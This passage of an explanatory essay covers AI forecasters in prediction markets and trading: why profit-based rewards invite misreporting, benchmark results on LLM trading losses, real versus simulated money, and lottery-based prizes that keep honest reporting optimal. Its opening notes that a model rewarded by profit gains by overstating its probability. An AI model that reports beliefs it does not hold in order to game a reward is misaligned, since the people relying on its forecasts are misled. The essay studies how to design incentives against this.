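Profit from this rule would be a bad training reward for the same reason. At a fixed price, it rises linearly with $r$, so a model whose actual estimate is 60% when the price is 50 cents would maximize its expected profit by reporting 100%. Honest reporting becomes optimal again if buying pushes the price steadily from $m$ to $r$, as it does in some automated markets. The extra cost of those contracts equals $(r-m)^2$, and the remaining profit equals the lead in Brier score.

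AI forecasters have often been accurate without being profitable. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), all five models in the main comparison were better calibrated than the market and had Brier scores similar to the market's. Yet GPT-5, which had the highest return, got back less than a dollar for each dollar it bet, and most of the models got back less than 90 cents. Win rates are also a poor guide to profit. When Zhang and colleagues' models traded on Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71% of the positions it held until the outcome but lost 1.9% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% of its positions and lost 0.1%.

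*ForecastGym* (2026) tested newer models by applying a fixed trading rule to forecasts made without seeing the price. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost between 4 and 6 cents per dollar when the rule held contracts until the outcome. The 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Terra's 231 trades ran from a 29-cent loss to a 19-cent gain, which is too wide to distinguish a good forecaster from a bad one. When the rule sold at the next forecast date instead, the models lost 11 to 14 cents per dollar, so the timing of the sale affected the estimated loss more than the choice of model did. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) also found, in a small preliminary test, that changing how an agent selected and sized its bets improved its results with the same forecasts.

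### What real money changes

A model that trades with real money doesn't receive any of it. Live trading differs from simulated trading mainly in which trades go through and what they cost. A contract bought for 50 cents may sell for only 48 a moment later, and the exchange charges fees. In Prediction Arena, live orders often failed because nobody would trade at the model's price. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) points out that many simulations ignore such problems and assume that every order fills completely at the closing price.

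All six of Zhang and colleagues' live Kalshi accounts lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. Four newer models traded with simulated money, and one of them, GPT-5.4, gained 1.2%. But that test lasted three days, GPT-5.4 made only five trades, and every simulated order went through automatically, so the difference in returns is almost no evidence of how models respond to real money.

The closest match is *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested cryptocurrency trading methods ranging from conventional machine learning to language-model agents, first on past prices and then in simulated accounts on a live exchange. The four best methods also traded real money, with each method's settings kept fixed. The real accounts ran from August 24 to September 21, 2026, while simulated trading was still under way, so real and simulated results can be compared over the same four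 weeks.

Comparing real and simulated accounts needs care, because even two simulations of the same method can give very different results. Over a period when holding bitcoin would have earned 30%, a Qwen-based method gained 11% in a simulation on recorded prices and 38% in its simulated account on the exchange. When simulations differ that much, a modest gap between real and simulated accounts over four weeks would be weak evidence that using real money had an effect. It also wouldn't show that the methods had become more careful.

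Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, recorded several hundred trading agents, most using simulated money and a few using real money. They pooled the two groups instead of comparing them. The agents typically borrowed enough to make their bets five times larger, however volatile the market was. A risk setting chosen by the user predicted how much they borrowed far better than market conditions did. Agents also picked the third-ranked asset on a list of top gainers 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked one, which their prompt left out. Anyone inferring an agent's beliefs from these trades would partly be measuring its settings and prompt.

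Real losses can still shape future systems, because developers will probably drop or change agents that lose money. This selection works even if money does not motivate any model, but it also favors lucky agents. Yu and colleagues tested 32 methods on 2025 prices. The two most profitable, both conventional machine-learning models, gained 72% and 63%, but in simulated trading the following summer they lost 9% and 33%.

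### Prizes that keep honesty the best policy

The simplest remedy is to pay each forecaster in proportion to its average proper score, whatever its rank. The organizer then can't fix the total cost in advance, and a slightly better forecaster earns only slightly more. A developer who has to pick a single model can at least treat small differences in average score as ties instead of trusting the ranking.

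More questions make luck less important, but many are needed. *Foresight Arena* (2026) predicts that good AI forecasters will beat busy markets by only 0.01 to 0.03 in Brier score. By the previous section's formula for the number of outcomes, detecting such a lead would take roughly 130 to 400 independent questions with probabilities near 50%, even if the forecaster always knew the true probability. Ranking hundreds of similar entries would take far more.

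It is harder to find independent questions than to find many of them. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters in several separate periods, with different forecast dates, so that the result of the 2024 election, for example, is uncertain in only one period. If testers wait for new periods, a model may be obsolete before the results arrive. Using past periods is faster, but the model may already have access to some of the outcomes.

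If there has to be a single prize, the organizer can award it by a lottery in which better scores bring better odds, as Sempere and Lawsen suggest. With $n$ forecasters, let $S_i$ be one minus forecaster $i$'s Brier score and $\bar S_{-i}$ the average for the others. One such lottery gives forecaster $i$ a chance of winning equal to

$$\frac{1 + S_i - \bar S_{-i}}{n}.$$

The forecaster can't change the others' scores, so it maximizes its chance of winning by maximizing its own expected score. In the two-person example, an honest report now wins 50% of the time and a report of 100% wins 45.5%. However, the winner is nearly random. Among 173 entrants, a bot whose Brier score was 0.10 better than the others' average would win 0.64% of the time, compared with 0.58% for an average bot.

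Witkowski, Freeman and Vaughan (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, reduce this drawback by holding a lottery for every event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance of choosing the best forecaster approaches 100%. But honest reporting is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if learning the outcome of one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, which rules out sets of questions that all depend on one election. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) uses a weaker standard of honesty, under which any report worth choosing must be close to the forecaster's belief.

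A lottery also does not change the prestige of a high score. If the organizer publishes the scores, a company whose model ranks first can advertise that rank even if it loses the draw. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, but many companies would then have little reason to enter.
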